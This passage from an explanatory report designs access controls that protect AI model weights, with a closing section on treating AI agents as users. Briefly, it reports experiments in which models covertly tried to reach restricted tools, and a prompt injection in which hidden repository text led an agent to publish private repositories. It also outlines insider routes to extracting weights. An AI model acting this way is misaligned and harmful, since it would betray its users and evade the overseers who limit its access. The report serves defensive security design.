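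Sandhu and colleagues are more permissive about common seniors. They think a senior role that combines two exclusive roles may be acceptable in some organisations, and they want the model to allow it. A role that can both read and unlock checkpoints would not be acceptable. Their private roles avoid the conflict because no role is above them, so two private roles cannot have a common senior. The laboratory can make Private Key Custodian exclusive with both Private Training Engineer and Private Storage Operator without removing any of the CTO's existing links.

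### Direct enrolment and comparison

None of these methods by itself stops an administrator from assigning a senior person directly to a role that carries raw read. If the CTO asks to join Private Training Engineer, the administrator can add them with one AssignUser command. A separation rule could bar anyone who is a CTO or Research Lead from holding that role, but it would also shut out leads who debug training runs, and anyone who can edit the rules can delete it. Crampton and Loizou give the example of Anne, who administers a set of roles without inheriting them but can assign herself to any of them. Every figure below therefore depends on who may change the assignments, links and rules.

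| Method | People who can obtain raw read | People who can obtain both raw read and key release | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 28 | 1 | Managers inherit access they may not need |
| Cut the managers' links | 16, or 17 if the product preserves implied links | 0, or 1 | Managers lose the junior roles' other permissions |
| Private roles for raw read | 16 | 0 | More roles; storage administration and key release still need separating |
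| Private subhierarchy including all research leads | 24 | 0 | Duplicates part of the hierarchy |
| Blocked inheritance | 28, or 16 if managers cannot activate the junior roles | 1, or 0 | The hierarchy no longer shows who has access |
| Neutral permission | 28, or 16 with floors | 1, or 0 | Every manager needs a floor |
| One-level inheritance | 27, if the CTO cannot activate junior roles | 0 | Breaks ordinary sharing; depends on the number of layers |
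| Limit on directly assigned permissions | 28 | 1 | Does not affect inherited access |
| Training Engineer and Storage Operator both exclusive with Key Custodian, after cutting the CTO's link to Security Manager | 28 | 0 | Separates functions without reducing raw read |

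## A role hierarchy for research, infrastructure and security staff

The laboratory can combine several of these methods in a redesign that cuts the managers' links, keeps the weight permissions in private roles and makes those roles exclusive. The redesign also moves raw read from the Training Engineers to the programs they run, which leaves only four people with it. All 148 people keep the same jobs.

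### Rebuilding the hierarchy

The administrator keeps the seven links that pass the sentence test, such as the one from Training Engineer to Researcher, and uses them only for permissions that many people need and that would do limited harm if misused. The administrator deletes the other seven, which connect managers to the people they supervise, and any implied links the product preserves.

Training Engineer, Storage Operator and Key Custodian now have no role above them, which makes them private roles without anyone having to create duplicates. Managers must get the permissions they still need from other roles. The administrator moves access to training measurements and mediated access to unreleased models down to Researcher, and places Research Lead directly above it. Security Manager goes directly above Security Analyst, whose members read the logs. A new Manager role, just above Staff,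 gives access to budgets, staffing reports and log entries about the manager's own team, along with the right to request changes to the team's membership. All four management roles inherit from Manager.

The sources support taking weights out of the management chain, but they do not describe what managers should have instead. The Manager role is invented for this example and is safe to share only if none of its permissions gives access to weights or keys.

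A manager can request a change in membership, but somebody else has to make it. Sandhu and colleagues note that if administrative roles are exclusive with all ordinary roles, administrators can manage access without being able to use it. Taken literally, that would cost the laboratory's administrators their email. The laboratory instead gives three of its ten Security Analysts an Access Administrator role. The other seven become Program Reviewers, who check programs that load the weights. A separation rule then bars anyone from holding two of these five roles:

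{Training Engineer, Storage Operator, Key Custodian, Access Administrator, Program Reviewer}, n = 2

Adding anyone to one of the five requires two administrators. This follows industry practice. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes access grants for weight storage that need approval from several people and expire. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* lists two-party authorization for access to weights among more than 100 controls.

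The manager can remove someone without anyone else's approval, and the system carries out the request at once. Sandhu and colleagues give an example of the opposite rule, in which a security officer can add people to a role but needs the chief security officer to remove them. At this laboratory, a mistaken addition could lead to the theft of the model, which is far worse than the day's work that might be lost to a mistaken removal.

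### What each group can do

Researchers, Evaluators and Research Leads work with results and models they can query but not copy. They can still misuse those models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets programs query a model. They used Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable, outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, and Anthropic closed it on the day it found out. Nobody took any weights.

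Training Engineers write the programs that train models and start the approved ones, but they no longer open the weight files themselves, in line with RAND's rules for SL3.

Storage Operators keep raw read access because they have to move files and restore them from backup. The files are encrypted, and no Storage Operator can release a key. Operators could still delete or damage a checkpoint, so the redesign protects the weights better from disclosure than from sabotage.

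Key Custodians approve the release of a key to a particular machine running a particular program. The key goes straight to the machine, so no custodian sees it. Two of the three custodians have to agree, in line with the two-person rule that Thiergart and colleagues propose for keys. At its highest security level, RAND would rule out any way to recover a lost key, but the laboratory keeps a recovery procedure because losing the only key to a checkpoint has the same effect as deleting the checkpoint.

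| Role | People | Raw read | Key release | Programs that load weights | Mediated access | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTO | 1 | No | No | No | All models | Own team |
| Research Lead | 8 | No | No | No | All models | Own team |
| Researcher, Evaluator | 75 | No | No | No | All models | No |
| Training Engineer | 12 | No | No | Write and start | All models | No |
| Infrastructure Manager | 3 | No | No | No | Released models | Own team |
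| Infrastructure Engineer | 30 | No | No | No | Released models | No |
| Storage Operator | 4 | Encrypted files | No | No | Released models | No |
| Security Manager | 2 | No | No | No | Released models | All |
| Key Custodian | 3 | No | Two must approve | No | Released models | All |
| Access Administrator | 3 of the 10 analysts | No | No | No | Released models | All |
| Program Reviewer | 7 of the 10 analysts | No | No | Approve | Released models | All |
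| Debugger | Normally empty | Temporary, in an isolated room | No | Temporary, in an isolated room | All models | No |
| Training Job | None; a program's account | Yes | Receives approved keys | Runs them | Not applicable | No |

### Who controls the training jobs

The Training Job account can read the files and also receives the keys. The laboratory no longer lets any person have both, but anyone who can make the account run a program of their choosing has the same access in practice.

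In this laboratory that could be many people. The 12 Training Engineers start programs in the training cluster, and the 30 Infrastructure Engineers administer its machines, where the decrypted weights sit in memory. Counting them changes the picture:

| Stage | People with raw read | People who could read weight files directly or through a training job, acting alone |
|---|---|---|
| Original hierarchy | 28 | 58 |
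| Weight permissions in private roles | 16 | 46 |
| Raw read moved from engineers to training jobs | 4 | 46 |
| Training jobs restricted as well | 4 | 4, who see only encrypted files |

Moving raw read to the jobs therefore achieves nothing until the laboratory also restricts the jobs. An auditor who looked only at the middle column would wrongly report a fall from 16 people to four.

The laboratory restricts them in three ways. The Training Job account runs only signed programs. A second Training Engineer and a Program Reviewer must approve a new or changed program before anyone can sign it. Infrastructure Engineers no longer log in to the training machines and instead change the machines' settings through files that need the same approval. In 2024, OpenAI described a similar arrangement in which it limits who can create or trigger the automated pipelines that build its infrastructure and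 requires several people to approve new code before it goes live.

RAND warns that such approvals are worthless if people can get around them, for example by using a command to force a change through or by editing the files directly. Reviewers also have to recognise dangerous code that looks harmless. For example, training uses a loss function, a formula that turns a model's errors into a single number. According to RAND, an engineer who can run the model with any loss function and see the result can easily extract the weights. The reviewers therefore allow only a fixed list of loss functions, and an engineer who wants a new one has to explain it.

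At SL4, RAND adds a wait of at least 24 hours between proposing and deploying a change to code that can access the weights. The wait is meant to stop an attacker who has taken over several employees' computers from proposing and approving a change overnight. RAND also recommends confidential computing, in which a protected part of the processor holds the key and runs only audited, signed code. This would keep the weights from the machines' administrators. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured it, but in 2024 RAND did not consider it ready for production use on the chips that run AI models.

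With these restrictions, a program's author can get weights out through a training job only if a second engineer and a reviewer collude or both miss something. Taking them from storage requires a Storage Operator and two Key Custodians. In the original hierarchy, the CTO could have taken the weights alone. Three people can still conspire, and a foreign intelligence service might recruit or threaten them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that even leading developers admit they cannot yet defend against insiders of this kind.

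### Four difficult cases

The error rate of a large training run jumps. Carla has seen this failure before and wants to look inside the last three checkpoints. She can already see the run's measurements, and she asks Farid, the engineer on duty, to start an approved diagnostic program. It reports ten statistics for each of 1,000 blocks of weights in each checkpoint. At four bytes per statistic, the output for all three is 120 kilobytes. RAND gives 400 kilobytes an hour as an example of an output limit for a server that holds weights, and at that rate Carla has the results within about 18 minutes. Copying a 1-terabyte model at the same rate would take about 285 years, or 28 with RAND's tenfold safety margin.

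This works only if somebody wrote the diagnostic in advance. If Carla needs a tool that opens the full weights, two administrators have to add her to the Debugger role until noon, and two custodians have to release a key to a machine in the isolated room. Five people then have raw read instead of four. While she is a Debugger, Carla can't request changes to her team. The design handles this case worst, because four other people have to be awake at three in the morning. During its largest runs, the laboratory should pay for an on-call rota or accept that some failures will wait until the day shift.

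When Farid is promoted to Research Lead, the personnel system ends all his old memberships by default. He keeps his general research permissions through his new role but can no longer write or start training programs. If he still trains models, he can ask to rejoin Training Engineer, provided nobody who reports to him gives the second approval for his programs. Because promotion now reduces access, some engineers will take it as an insult, and a few may turn down management roles. The laboratory can soften this by making clear that the CTO has no access to the weights either.

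The third case involves Grace, one of the Infrastructure Managers. A disk fails while three of the four Storage Operators are ill and the fourth is on a plane. Two administrators add Grace to Storage Operator for 24 hours. She can restore the files from backup, but she sees only encrypted data and cannot release a key, so she has far less access during the emergency than the old hierarchy gave her every day. Training two Infrastructure Engineers as deputies would still be better, since Grace may not have replaced a disk in years. A start-up with six employees could not staff all these roles, and would have to rely partly on approvals and logs instead of dividing duties among different people.

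Then Hugo, the CTO, asks for a copy of the newest model on his laptop to show investors. RAND's SL2 rules already forbid this, since weights may be stored only on servers. No single person in the laboratory could give him a usable copy. A Storage Operator could hand over the file, but it would be encrypted, and the custodians may release keys only to machines running approved programs. Hugo needs only mediated access for a demonstration, and he already has it.

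A harder problem is that everyone who could refuse Hugo may work for him. He cannot activate a Key Custodian's role, but he might be able to dismiss a Key Custodian, and no arrangement of roles prevents that. RAND's SL4 measures include giving the security team a veto, "formally and in practice", over decisions that could undermine security, and making sure employees know whom to tell outside the company, such as the FBI, if a senior official is involved. The laboratory could also have its Security Managers report to the board instead of to Hugo, though this is a suggestion for this example, not one of RAND's measures.

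### Where the design slows work

Training Engineers bear most of the burden. They used to change a program and run it the same afternoon. Now they wait for two approvals, and they would wait another day if the laboratory adopted RAND's 24-hour rule. RAND acknowledges that reviewing security before each sensitive action may cause significant delay. It also thinks that popular machine-learning software would probably fail a strict review because it depends on so many other packages, so the laboratory might have to rewrite tools that its engineers now download for free.

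Some of RAND's experts thought limits on output were extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to it. Carla's two nights suggest that both groups could be right, depending on whether an approved diagnostic exists.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company tightened its research environments after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI isolated programs that run model-generated code, reduced standing privileges (access that people or programs have all the time) and expanded its monitoring. It paused one stage of training on its latest models for two weeks, and many jobs were still on hold in August 2026. The company describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimates that monitoring alone uses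 about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. Most of these changes concerned what AI models might do, and OpenAI made them in a hurry. A laboratory that restricted its training jobs before an incident would probably face less expense and delay.

If the new roles are too inconvenient, people will ask for broad exceptions. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that exceptions are sometimes vital for research and that it pairs them with other controls. It also described using GPT-4 to suggest specific roles to employees who request access, with a person checking the suggestions, so that employees rely less on broad roles.

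### AI agents as users

The roles so far, apart from Training Job, belong to people. In 1996 Sandhu and colleagues allowed for users that were "intelligent autonomous agents such as robots", but in 2004 ANSI limited users to human beings "for simplicity reasons". Most US government definitions of insider risk also refer to a person, as Pistillo, Stix and colleagues point out in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026), although AI models now have authorised access to sensitive networks and can misuse it or make mistakes. They cite experiments in which models covertly tried to reach restricted tools, but add that this does not show a model will do the same when deployed.

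Carla uses an AI agent, a program built on a language model that chooses and carries out its own actions, to follow training runs and draft her weekly report. The quickest way to set it up is to let it log in as Carla. If each of the 28 people with raw read in the original laboratory had run ten agents this way, 280 more programs would have had raw read without appearing in any list of role members. Carla no longer has raw read, but an agent with her access could still read staffing reports and request the removal of an engineer. On the night she joined the Debugger role, it could also have requested weights.

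An outsider may be able to steer the agent. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a report that an instruction hidden in a public code repository led an agent to read and publish its user's private repositories. In another of the paper's examples, an agent asked to summarise one repository's open issues needs two read-only tools. A common type of access token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, across every repository its user can reach.

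Impersonation also makes the logs misleading. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues, 2025) reports that systems often record an agent's action as if its user had done it. The paper recommends that agents act by delegated authority, with credentials that name both the person and the agent. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft paper from the US standards agency NIST, similarly proposes separate identities for agents, linked to the people they work for.

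The laboratory therefore creates a Run Reporter role for the agent, with permission to read training measurements and save drafts in one folder. When the agent acts for someone, it gets only the permissions that both of them have:

permissions(agent acting for u) = permissions(agent's role) ∩ permissions(u)

Using the intersection is a choice made for this example, but it fits South and colleagues' advice to match an agent's permissions to those of the people who will see its output. If a Storage Operator asks the agent about a training run, the agent cannot pass on measurements that the operator isn't allowed to see.

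Separate identities create a new problem for approvals. Sandhu and colleagues warned that separation of duty breaks down if one person has two user identifiers. A Training Engineer with an agent has exactly that, and could propose a program under their own name and have the agent give the second approval. The laboratory can count responsible people instead of accounts, where owner(x) is the person responsible for account x:

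|{ owner(x) : x proposed or approved the program }| ≥ 3

It is simpler to bar agents from approving anything that involves the weights. They can still write training programs, which the reviewers treat as they would an engineer's work.

How narrow an agent's role should be is less settled. Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, but leave the question open. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that their paper drew more than 600 formal responses. If the role is too narrow, the agent keeps requesting more access, and its user stops reading the requests. Parkinson and colleagues cite one company's report that users of its coding agent approved 93 percent of its requests.

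*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that companies settled for roles because nobody could set a person's permissions separately for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the permissions when it assigns the work, and an agent cannot misuse a credential it never received. However, the software may grant too many permissions or too few.

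Parkinson and colleagues would let an agent start with very little, borrow more for a limited time and pay for it from a budget. The price rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination, such as untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel to the outside. For an agent that has k of those three properties, the multiplier is

s = 1 / (1 − k/3)

This gives 1.5 for one property and 3 for two, and the system refuses the third. The properties stay with the session after the agent gives up the access, because the agent may remember what it read. The scheme is a proposal, and nobody has yet shown that agents would respond sensibly to these values. The laboratory can adopt the simplest part now by denying every agent raw read and key release, whatever the task.

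Agents also start other agents. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) recommends giving each new agent its own identity and only the access its task needs, rather than all of its parent's access. Otherwise permissions would pass down a chain of agents, as they once passed up the laboratory's hierarchy to senior staff.

When Farid was promoted, the personnel system ended his memberships but not those of the agents he had set up as a Training Engineer. South and colleagues recommend a formal retirement procedure that deletes an agent's identity everywhere, because revoking its current credentials is not enough. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system called VERA, which lets a shared agent keep its access as long as at least one independent chain of authorisation is still valid. This is convenient for a team that depends on the agent, but an administrator who withdraws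 Farid's authorisation has to check whether somebody else's is still valid.
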